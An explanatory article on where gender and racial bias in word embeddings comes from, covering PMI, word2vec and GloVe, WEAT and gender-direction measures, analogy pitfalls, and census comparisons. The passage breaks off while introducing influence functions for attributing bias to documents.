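# Where gender and racial bias in word embeddings comes from: training text, learning method and measurement

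## How word embeddings are learned and how their bias is measured

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word in a computer program. An algorithm learns the numbers from a large collection of text, called a corpus, by tracking which words occur near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cherry" and "strawberry", end up with similar vectors. Linguists had the underlying idea in the 1950s. Embeddings became routine in language software after 2013, when a program called word2vec made them quick to produce. Developers used them for tasks such as web search and document classification.

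In 2016 and 2017, researchers found that widely used embeddings reproduce stereotypes. "Nurse" lay closer to "she" than to "he", and names common among Black Americans lay closer to unpleasant words than names common among white Americans did. These associations could have come from the training text, the learning algorithm, or the arithmetic used to detect them, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributes.

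The embeddings in this debate are an older kind that gives each word one fixed vector. Most products now run on language models, which compute a new vector each time a word appears, so "Will" the man's name and "will" the verb get different vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) still teach the older kind first in their university textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, and the newer kind builds on it. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* that social scientists also still use fixed embeddings. They train an embedding on decades of newspapers, for example, and use the vectors to measure the newspapers' stereotypes, which works only if the stereotypes in the vectors came from the newspapers.

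### Counting which words occur together

Suppose the whole corpus is four sentences: "She thanked the nurse." "He thanked the doctor." "The nurse said she slept." "The doctor said he slept." Let two words co-occur if they stand at most two places apart in the same sentence. Counting every pair in both directions gives 48 co-occurrences, and the rows for four of the words look like this:

| | the | thanked | said | slept | she | he | nurse | doctor | total |
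|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| doctor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| she | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| he | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Raw counts flatter common words. "Nurse" co-occurs with "the" twice and with "she" only once, but "the" is everywhere. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would give:

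PMI(w, c) = log [ n(w, c) × N / (n(w) × n(c)) ]

Here n(w, c) is the number of times the two words co-occur, n(w) and n(c) are their totals, and N is the total for the whole table. For "nurse" and "she" the fraction is 1 × 48 / (5 × 5) = 1.92, so the pair occurs almost twice as often as expected by chance, and the natural logarithm gives a PMI of 0.65. For "nurse" and "the", whose total is 10, the fraction is 2 × 48 / (5 × 10), which is also 1.92, so the higher count is entirely due to "the" being common.

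"Nurse" and "he" never co-occur, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. A common fix is positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces all negative values with zero. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) offers an intuition for why this loses so little information. People easily associate "snow" with Canada, but would hardly think to mention that "desert" doesn't go with it.

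Researchers choose the size of the window, usually between one and ten words on each side, and the associations they measure in the same text depend on that choice. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a window of two words gives "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, other fictional schools as its nearest neighbours, while a window of five gives Harry Potter words such as "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

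### Compressing the table into vectors

Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from English Wikipedia, which gives a table of nearly 36 billion cells, most of them empty. Embedding algorithms replace each row with a few hundred numbers.

Word2vec comes in two forms. CBOW (continuous bag of words) predicts a word from its neighbours, and skip-gram predicts the neighbours from the word. Skip-gram is usually trained with negative sampling, a method known as SGNS. It gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour, and fills them with random numbers. Then it runs through the corpus. When it reaches "apricot jam", it treats the pair as a real example and draws a few random words, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix", as fake neighbours of "apricot". For each pair, it multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products (the dot product),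 and converts the result into a probability that the pair is real. It then adjusts the vectors slightly to raise the probability for "jam" and lower it for "Tolstoy" and "matrix". After the last pass, only the vectors are kept.

No table of counts appears anywhere in this procedure, but it approximates one all the same. Take "nurse" and "she" again, with one fake neighbour for every real one. "Nurse" has five real neighbours, so the algorithm draws five fake ones, and each has a 5 in 48 chance of being "she". That makes 25/48, or about 0.52, expected fake pairs against one real pair. The best guess is therefore that a "nurse"–"she" pair is real with odds of 1.92 to 1. The dot product is the logarithm of those odds: 0.65, exactly the PMI. Levy and Goldberg proved the general result. If the vectors are long enough to fit every pair independently, the dot product settles at PMI minus log k,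 where k is the number of fake neighbours per real one. (In practice word2vec draws its fake words by frequency raised to the power 3/4, which favours rare words a little and moves the target accordingly.)

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, takes the more direct route of building the table first and then fitting vectors to it. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, define the fit by a loss, a total of errors that training makes as small as it can:

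J = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

- Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i. The window reaches ten words to each side, and a neighbour d words away adds 1/d to the count.
- wᵢ is the vector of word i, uⱼ is the vector of word j as a neighbour, and wᵢ · uⱼ is their dot product.
- bᵢ and cⱼ are single numbers, one per word, which mostly soak up how common each word is. Statisticians call them bias terms, in a sense that has nothing to do with stereotypes.
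- f is a weight. It equals (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for anything higher.
- The two sums run over every pair of words in the vocabulary.

The expression in brackets is the error for one pair, which is the difference between the value the vectors give and the logarithm of the actual count. The weight determines how much that error adds to the total. A pair with a count of 100 has the full weight of 1, while a count of 10 gives a weight of 0.18 and a count of 1 gives 0.03. Pairs that never co-occur have a weight of zero, so they add nothing. Pennington and colleagues estimate that these pairs make up 75 to 95% of the table.

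*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024), which compares such methods, writes SGNS in the same form, as a weighted sum of squared errors with PMI minus log k as its target. The two algorithms are therefore mathematically similar, but they treat word pairs that never occur together differently. In the four-sentence corpus, the pair "nurse" and "he" contributes nothing to the GloVe loss, whereas SGNS sometimes draws "he" as a fake neighbour of "nurse" and pushes the two apart. If a large part of a stereotype lies in what people don't write, the two algorithms could give different results from the same text.

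Neither algorithm can reproduce its table exactly, because the vectors hold far fewer numbers than the table has cells. The difference between the corpus statistics and the values reconstructed from the vectors is the reconstruction error. Levy and Goldberg measured how far SGNS, with one fake neighbour per real one, fell short of the best possible value of its objective. The shortfall was 31.4% with vectors of 100 numbers, 29.4% with 500 and 7.4% with 1,000. The errors are larger for rare pairs, because training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more heavily.

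Some of this error makes embeddings useful. In a raw table, "car" and "automobile" have separate columns, so occurring near one does not make a word more similar to words that occur near the other. Short vectors have too few dimensions to preserve such distinctions, so similar words are represented alike, which adds links that the text never contained. The same process could give "nurse" a stronger link to "she" than the counts support, if words similar to "nurse" have that link. It could also weaken a link that was in the counts, and the mathematics does not rule out either outcome.

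### Cosine similarity and two kinds of association

The standard way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

cos(v, w) = v · w / (|v| |w|)

The cosine of two word vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Without the division, frequent words would look similar to everything, because their vectors tend to be longer. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using Wikipedia counts for just three neighbouring words, "pie", "data" and "computer". The cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

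Two words have a first-order association if they occur near each other, as "wrote" and "book" do, and a second-order association if they occur near the same other words, as "wrote" and "said" do. Words can have a second-order association even if they never occur near each other. The cosine between two rows of a count table measures second-order association. In the four-sentence corpus, "nurse" and "doctor" never co-occur, but their rows have a cosine of 0.86.

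For gender, "nurse" co-occurs with "she" and never with "he", yet its cosine with both is 0.68. The 1 in the "she" column of the "nurse" row does not raise its cosine with "she", because "she" does not co-occur with itself and so has a 0 in that column. "Nurse" shares only "the", "thanked" and "said" with either pronoun. In a large corpus, words that co-occur usually also share contexts, because a word that often stands near "she" will also stand near "her", "mother" and other words that surround "she". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), however, note in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Writers mention a nurse's sex when it is unexpected, so a first-order count of those phrases would associate nursing with men, even though the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female".

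GloVe learns two vectors for each word, and Pennington and colleagues add them together because this slightly improves results. The dot product of two such sums contains wᵢ · uⱼ, the term that training fits to the co-occurrence of the two words. Cosines between standard GloVe vectors therefore mix first-order and second-order association. Word2vec users normally discard the neighbour vectors, so cosines between word2vec vectors mainly reflect second-order association.

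### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues measure gender bias as a position along a line. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives an arrow that points from "he" to "she". A single pair would be unreliable, because "man" is also an exclamation and a verb, and because the counts in any finite corpus are noisy. They therefore compute the arrows for ten pairs, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They then use principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which a set of vectors varies most, to get a single vector g of length 1, called the gender direction.

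A word's gender score is the cosine between its vector and g. If g points towards the female words, a positive score for "receptionist" puts it on the female side. To score a whole embedding, some researchers average the absolute value of the cosine over a list of words that should be gender-neutral, such as occupations. Others use a difference between two cosines instead of a principal component, as Valentini and colleagues do with cos(w, "she") − cos(w, "he").

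By construction, scores of this sort miss what Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. Stereotyped words can cluster with one another even when none is closer to "he" than to "she". For example, "receptionist" may still lie closer to "softball" than to "football" after every gendered word is deleted from an embedding, because the associations of "receptionist" and "softball" with women helped determine their positions.

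### The Word Embedding Association Test

The other standard measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is adapted from psychology's Implicit Association Test. In the original test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can, and psychologists take faster sorting as a sign that the person links the two categories. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced WEAT, which replaces reaction times with cosines between word vectors. *Science* published the work in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan).

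WEAT needs four sets of words. Two are targets, X and Y, for example eight science words ("physics", "chemistry", "NASA") and eight arts words ("poetry", "dance", "Shakespeare"). The other two are attributes, A and B, for example eight male words ("he", "brother", "uncle") and eight female ones ("she", "sister", "aunt"). Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

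The effect size compares the two target sets:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The effect size runs from −2 to 2. To get a p-value, researchers regroup the target words in every possible way into two sets of the same size and calculate the share of regroupings that give a larger difference than the original one. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 groupings.

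A small example with invented vectors shows how the effect size behaves. The only attribute words are "he", with vector (1, 0, 0), and "she", with vector (0, 1, 0). Every target word has a vector of length 1, so its first two numbers are its cosines with "he" and "she". The vector for "physics" is (0.50, 0.20, 0.84) in embedding P and (0.303, 0.300, 0.905) in embedding Q.

| | P: "he" | P: "she" | P: s | Q: "he" | Q: "she" | Q: s |
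|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.003 |
| chemistry | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.002 |
| poetry | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.300 | 0.302 | −0.002 |
| dance | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.300 | 0.303 | −0.003 |

In P the science words average 0.25 and the arts words −0.25. The difference is 0.50 and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.255, so the effect size is 1.96. In Q every score is a hundred times smaller, and so is the standard deviation, so the effect size is again 1.96. This is close to the maximum, even though gaps this small would rarely change how a program ranks items by cosine. The effect size can also fall when the difference grows. If the score of "physics" in P rises from 0.30 to 0.90, which makes it far more male, the effect size falls to 1.70 because the standard deviation grows faster than the difference.

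The effect size measures how cleanly the two target sets separate, and it allows comparison between embeddings whose cosines run on different scales. But it is a poor guide to how large an association is. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that in real vectors, with one word in each set, a difference of 0.001 between "dog" and "cat" produced the maximum effect size, 2.0. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues themselves warned against interpreting the numbers like those of the psychological test. The "subjects" of a WEAT are words, so a small p-value means that the pattern holds across the words on the list. It does not indicate whether the pattern would reappear if the embedding were retrained.

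### Where a bias score can come from

Ethayarajh and colleagues asked whether such associations came from the training data, the embedding model or noise. Word frequency and the bias measure itself are also possible causes.

The most obvious source of bias is the training text. If "nurse" appears near "she" and near the words that surround "she" in a corpus, any faithful summary of that corpus will also associate "nurse" with "she". The text doesn't necessarily reflect the world, as the "male nurse" example shows.

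The learning method can also change the associations found in the text, through the context window, the weights, the treatment of word pairs that never occur together, and the reconstruction error. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues wrote that algorithms such as GloVe "substantially amplify the signal" in simple co-occurrence probabilities. Their evidence was pilot work on free associations, the words people think of when they hear another word, so it doesn't show whether the algorithms also strengthen stereotypes. Testing that requires applying the same measure to the corpus and the vectors. Cosine similarity can be used for both, since each row of a table of co-occurrence counts is a vector, but the results aren't fully comparable. Cosine between rows measures second-order association (whether two words appear with the same other words), while cosine between standard GloVe vectors also reflects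 first-order association (whether the two words appear together).

Word frequency is harder to attribute to the text, the learning method or the measurement alone. How often "he" and "she" occur is a fact about the text, but it isn't a stereotype. Valentini and colleagues found that frequent words get similar vectors even after random shuffling has removed every real association from the corpus. A score that compares a word's closeness to "he" and to "she" may therefore partly reflect which pronoun is more common.

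Measured bias varies by chance between training runs because training starts from random vectors and processes the data in a partly random order. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained GloVe repeatedly on the same articles from Simple English Wikipedia with the same settings. The WEAT score for science and arts averaged 0.957, with a standard deviation of 0.150 between runs. With that much variation, two runs on identical text will commonly differ by 0.2, which is more than enough to hide the effect of removing a single typical article.

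Besides dividing by the spread, WEAT depends on which words the researcher chooses, and that choice can determine the result. In one embedding that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, "door" scored as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female than "curtain" when they were "man" and "woman".

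## The first measurements: Google News in 2016 and web text in 2017

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined a set of word vectors that anyone could download and that was already popular with developers. Word2vec had learned the vectors from Google News articles, representing each of three million words and phrases with 300 numbers. The researchers took the 50,000 most frequent entries and kept only the short lower-case ones, which left 26,377. They wrote that one might have hoped for little gender bias, because professional journalists had written many of the articles.

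### Occupations between "he" and "she"

"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" first scored occupation words by their position along the line from "he" to "she". The most female were "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and the most male were "maestro", "skipper", "protege" and "philosopher". Ten Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The scores generally matched the judgments, but with many exceptions. The rank correlation between them was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

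A single direction, the gender direction, accounted for most of the variance in the vector differences within their ten gendered word pairs. With ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, each component would account for roughly a tenth. This result describes only those pairs, not the whole vocabulary. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took to confirm that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. But random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the typical occupation leaned only modestly, and the stereotypes were concentrated in the occupations at the two extremes.

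They also measured indirect bias between pairs of neutral words. They removed each word's component along the gender direction and calculated what fraction of the pair's original cosine similarity was lost. The loss was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball", 35% for "waitress" and "softball", and about zero for "pitcher" and "softball", which are related through the sport itself.

### The analogies, and the rule against repeating a word

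The paper became famous for an analogy. Vector arithmetic can complete "man is to king as woman is to ..." by subtracting "man" from "king", adding "woman" and finding the nearest word, "queen". The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker".

To avoid choosing the questions themselves, Bolukbasi and colleagues also had a program generate analogies. It searched for pairs of words whose difference was as close to parallel as possible with the difference between "she" and "he", skipping pairs too far apart to be related. Ten crowd workers rated each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of the workers called 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and at least half called 29 pairs stereotyped, such as "sewing" and "carpentry" or "nurse" and "surgeon". An earlier workshop paper, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*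 (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), had found a similar share of stereotyped pairs, 21% of 1,000.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, pointed out a problem with the standard arithmetic. The code never returns a word that was in the question. "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" is therefore impossible, whatever the vectors are like. The formula behind the arithmetic shows how much this matters. For "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", each candidate word d gets the score

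cos(d, "doctor") + cos(d, "woman") − cos(d, "man")

and the highest score wins. Here are three candidates with invented cosines:

| Candidate | with "doctor" | with "woman" | with "man" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| physician | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

"Doctor" has a cosine of 1 with itself, so it scores higher than "nurse", even though "nurse" is clearly closer to "woman" than to "man". "Nurse" ranks first only when the rule excludes "doctor".

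When Nissim and colleagues switched the rule off and reran the questions on the Google News vectors, "doctor" came back as "doctor" and "computer programmer" as "computer programmer". These results don't show that the vectors are free of bias, because an unrestricted search mostly returns the word it was given and so would miss a real stereotype. Without the rule, "man is to king as woman is to ..." tends to return "king" instead of "queen", and accuracy on a standard set of analogy questions fell from 71% to 21%.

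The restricted search is still informative. In the table, the rule removes "doctor", but the gender terms put "nurse" ahead of "physician". Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the same thing in the real vectors. "He is to doctor as she is to ..." gave "nurse" before they removed the gender direction and "physician" afterwards, though how much bias survives that removal is disputed. The analogy therefore indicates that "nurse" leans female relative to other medical words. It is not evidence that the embedding rules out women as doctors, although many readers took it that way.

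The program that generated the 150 pairs is more reliable. Nissim and colleagues found that its formula still matched "doctor" with "nurse" for "he" and "she" without the rule. But it can't pair a word with itself either, since the difference would be zero, and its results depend on the maximum distance allowed between paired words and on the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 words, the female counterpart of "doctor" was "doctors" at a maximum distance of 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9, "midwife" at 1.0 (the original setting) and "woman" at 1.2. With 100,000 words, it was "gynecologist" every time. "Computer programmer" isn't among the 50,000 most frequent entries, so the analogy in the paper's title must have come from the standard arithmetic.

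Researchers' expectations can distort results more than the settings do. In a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police". Nissim and colleagues discovered that Manzini's team had entered the query backwards and had actually found "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Manzini's team had looked through a list of top results for biased examples and found some even with the query reversed.

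So the count of 29 stereotyped pairs in 150 is valid only as a description of one list made with one set of settings. The objection doesn't affect the occupation scores, their correlation with the crowd's judgments or the gender direction, because none of these involve analogies. Nissim and colleagues object to analogies as a way to measure bias, but they maintain that embeddings contain human biases.

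Bolukbasi and colleagues also warned that using embeddings can amplify bias, and gave a hypothetical example. Carnegie Mellon University's directory had 127 nearly identical web pages for computer science graduate students. A search engine that used the embedding could rank John's page above Mary's because computing terms lie closer to male names. This is a reasonable concern about products, but the team didn't run such a search. The example also doesn't address whether the associations are stronger in the vectors than in the news articles, which would implicate the learning method.

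### Psychology's tests on web text

Caliskan and colleagues also used ready-made vectors, partly to leave themselves fewer choices that could sway the results. Theirs came from GloVe, trained on 840 billion words of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They took their word lists from published psychology experiments and ran ten WEATs. In the supplement, they repeated all ten on the Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used. The effect sizes, which can't exceed 2, were as follows:

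| Test | GloVe, web pages | word2vec, Google News |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Names from a résumé experiment, same word lists | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Names from a résumé experiment, shorter word lists | 1.28 | 0.72 |
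| Male and female names, career and family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical illness, temporary and permanent | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The comparison of flowers with insects served as a check, since hardly anyone disputes that people find flowers more pleasant. The gender tests gave large effects of nearly the same size in both embeddings.

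The names for the first racial test came from a 1998 experiment on implicit associations, which used 50 European American names, such as "Brad" and "Meredith", and 50 African American names, such as "Darnell" and "Latoya". Caliskan and colleagues dropped the African American names that were too rare in the web text to have usable vectors, then deleted the same number of European American names at random, which left 32 in each group. The other two racial tests used names from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Résumés with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In the web vectors, the European American names from this experiment were also closer to pleasant words than the African American names were.

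The racial results were much less stable than the gender results. On Google News, the effect for the first set of names fell from 1.41 to 0.58. Caliskan and colleagues suggested that the names were too rare to give reliable counts in the smaller corpus of about 100 billion words. That is plausible, and it would also explain why the association for old and young people's names vanished. But the two embeddings differ in both text and algorithm, so the comparison can't show which caused the drop. Later work has raised further doubts about the name tests.

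### Jobs, names and a century of census data

Caliskan and colleagues compared word vectors with employment and census statistics as well as with human attitudes. They scored each word by taking its average cosine with female words, subtracting its average cosine with male words, and dividing by the standard deviation of all those cosines. For 50 occupations, the score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in the job in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as "Kelly" and "Jordan", it had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with that name who were women in the 1990 census.

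The team adjusted the word lists before calculating both figures. The vectors covered only single words, so the team shortened occupations such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those with no such short form. It also discarded the fifth of the name vectors that least resembled those of typical names, since a word such as "Will" has other uses.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, extended the comparison back to 1910. They averaged the vectors of female words and, separately, those of male words, then scored each occupation by how much closer its vector was to one average than to the other. On the Google News vectors, a linear fit to these scores explained 50% of the variation in women's share of occupations in 2015, compared with 81% (the square of 0.90) for Caliskan and colleagues. Caliskan and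 colleagues had found that occupation scores from the two embeddings correlate at 0.88, so the different occupation lists and formulas probably explain part of the gap.

To study the past, Garg and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had trained with SGNS on American English books and other texts, one for each decade. In every decade, occupations with more women had more female scores, although the relationship was looser and sometimes explained as little as 12% of the variation. A single line for all the decades explained nearly as much of the variation (24%) as a model with an adjustment for each decade (30%), so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1920 as in 1980. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average score moved towards neutral as women entered more occupations.

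Ethnicity was harder to measure. Garg and colleagues represented each group by 20 typical surnames. Scores based on these surnames accounted for 28% of the variation in the Hispanic share of workers across occupations in 2010, but only 6.5% for the Asian share. The researchers left out Black Americans because their method produced almost the same surnames for Black and white Americans, so the century-long series can't be used to check the first-name tests of Caliskan and colleagues.

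The embeddings reflected attitudes as well as headcounts. Students at Princeton University had rated stereotypes of Chinese people in surveys in 1933, 1951 and 1969. Changes in those ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in how the embeddings' associations changed. In the 1910 vectors, the adjectives closest to Asian surnames, relative to white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "passive", "complacent" and "sensitive". For adjectives about women and men, the largest change from one decade to the next came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement.

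Two results suggested that the embeddings reflected more than the make-up of the workforce. In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the male words. And when Garg and colleagues subtracted what the 2015 workforce figures predicted from both the Google News scores and crowd workers' stereotype ratings, the remainders still correlated at 0.81. They concluded that everyday language is more biased than the workforce alone would suggest.

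Other researchers compared places instead of decades. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues trained separate embeddings on 2018 tweets from 99 countries and from the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. In states where the embeddings more strongly associated words such as "dangerous" and "scary" with women, women earned less relative to men. This association accounted for 51% of the variation in the pay gap. In 2023, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the career, mathematics and science tests to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and Common Crawl text in 75, and found stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries.

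### Do the vectors mirror their text?

From results like these, researchers inferred that embeddings copy their bias from the text. Caliskan and colleagues wrote that text corpora contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post announcing their preprint, added that AI trained on language "will inevitably imbibe these biases as well". The workshop paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues also attributed the stereotypes to the training data. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) made the more cautious claim that such measures quantify bias in the embedding "and presumably, the underlying text corpus".

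Part of the inference is sound. Word2vec and GloVe start from random numbers and learn only from the corpus, so the information about which jobs go with which sex, such as "nurse" with "she" and "plumber" with "he", has to come from the text. Garg and colleagues also used the same algorithm for every decade, so the algorithm alone can't explain why the scores changed in step with the workforce.

A correlation does not measure the size of the bias. Suppose that, on some scale, a corpus associates "nurse" with women at 0.2, "teacher" at 0.1 and "engineer" at −0.2. An algorithm that doubled every association would give 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4, but the correlation with the census would be the same. It would also be the same if the algorithm shifted every word towards the male side by an equal amount. A correlation of 0.90 could therefore come from an algorithm that copies the text's stereotypes, doubles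 them or halves them.

Comparing the scores directly with the census doesn't solve this, since percentages of workers and distances between vectors have no common unit. The one natural reference point is an occupation with equal numbers of men and women. Such occupations scored close to neutral on Google News, but in the historical embeddings they were closer to male words. Writers might have portrayed those jobs as men's work, or the difference could come from the algorithm or from "he" being more common than "she" in older books. The census can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, and neither can the crowd's ratings, which measure what people believe rather than what they wrote.

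Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared occupation scores from word2vec trained on Google News with scores from GloVe trained on web pages. The rank correlation was 0.81, which suggested to them that the stereotypes weren't an artifact of one corpus or of word2vec's method. The correlation does make a quirk of one corpus or one algorithm unlikely, but both algorithms compress much the same co-occurrence statistics, so any distortion from the compression could appear in both. Garg and colleagues ran a better test by keeping the text fixed and repeating their historical analysis with singular value decomposition, an older way of compressing a large table. The results were similar, but because this method also compresses the data, they could still contain a distortion from compression.

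Friedman and colleagues also kept the text fixed, and the choice of algorithm made a clear difference. They trained four algorithms on the same American tweets: both forms of word2vec, GloVe, and fastText, a relative of word2vec that builds word vectors from fragments of words. The table shows how much of the variation between states each one accounted for:

| Words and statistic | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | fastText |
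|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat words and the pay gap | 61% | 37% | 30% | 38% |
| Crime words and women's share of state legislators | 49% | 33% | 19% | 17% |
| Science and technology words and women's share of maths and computing degrees | 30% | 28% | 30% | 26% |

The first two rows use the same tweets, but their agreement with the outside world depends heavily on the algorithm. The percentages are probably too high, because Friedman and colleagues selected words from each set that improved the fit on the same 51 regions. With so few data points, some of the spread between the percentages will also be due to chance. They used skip-gram for their other experiments because it gave the closest fit. That is sensible for predicting pay gaps, but it doesn't mean skip-gram represents the tweets most faithfully.

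Text can also differ from the world it describes, and a vector then can't match both. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that counting phrases such as "male nurse" and "female quarterback" would make "nurse" more male than "quarterback". In the vectors, "nurse" is correctly the more female word because they also draw on the other words around it. Whether the vectors are faithful to the text depends on which of its statistics one uses as the standard, and agreement with the census doesn't show which one to use.

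A direct test would measure the same associations in the corpus and in the vectors, or change the corpus and retrain the embedding. Outside researchers could do neither for the Google News vectors, because Google had released them without the articles.

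## Estimating how much one document contributes to bias

A researcher who has the whole corpus can delete part of it, train the embedding again and see whether the bias score changes. In 2019, Brunet and colleagues turned this idea into a method for estimating how much each document adds to an embedding's bias. They used GloVe embeddings trained on Simple English Wikipedia and on 20 years of the New York Times. The newspaper corpus has 1,412,846 articles and almost a billion words.

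They call the quantity they want to know the differential bias:

differential bias of p = B(w) − B(w̃)

Here p is a part of the corpus, usually one document. The embedding w comes from the whole corpus, and w̃ comes from the corpus without p. B is any score that turns an embedding into a single number, such as the WEAT effect size. If the effect size is 1.00 with an article and 0.98 without it, the article's differential bias is 0.02. Differential bias is positive when the article raises the score and negative when it lowers it. The part can also be a paragraph or everything by one author, as long as it is small compared with the corpus.

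Computing w̃ by deleting an article and retraining is impractical for 1.4 million articles. Pennington and colleagues needed 14 minutes for each pass over the table from a six-billion-word corpus, using all 32 cores of their machine, and they ran 100 passes. The New York Times corpus is about a sixth of that size. Even if each retraining took only an hour, doing this for every article, one at a time, would take 161 years.

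The bias score also varies by chance between identical training runs, which makes one article's effect harder to measure. On Wikipedia, measuring a differential bias of 0.01 with a standard error of half that would take about 1,800 trainings with the article and 1,800 without it. Estimating the effect from finished vectors avoids most of this variation, because both scores in the subtraction come from the same training run. Brunet and colleagues still averaged each estimate over ten embeddings with different random starts.

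### Subtracting a document from the table

GloVe uses the text only to build its table of co-occurrence counts, and that table is a sum. Each document has a small table of its own, and adding them all up gives the table for the corpus, provided that no context window runs from one document into the next. Removing document k is therefore a subtraction:

X̃ = X − X⁽ᵏ⁾

Suppose that each sentence of the four-sentence corpus is a document, and that "The nurse said she slept" goes. The row for "nurse" changes like this:

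| Row for "nurse" | the | thanked | said | she |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole corpus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the removed document | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| what remains | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new table is easy to get because nobody has to recount the other documents, and the rows for words that the document doesn't contain stay the same. It is harder to find the vectors that GloVe would have learned from the new table.

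### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining a model without actually retraining it. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much a fitted model depended on single observations, usually with very small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

Training looks for the parameters that minimize a loss. At the minimum, the slope of the loss (the gradient) is zero in every direction. Removing a data point changes the loss, and the old parameters are then usually slightly away from the new minimum. The slope at the old parameters shows which way the new minimum lies. Dividing that slope by the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the parameters move, gives the distance.

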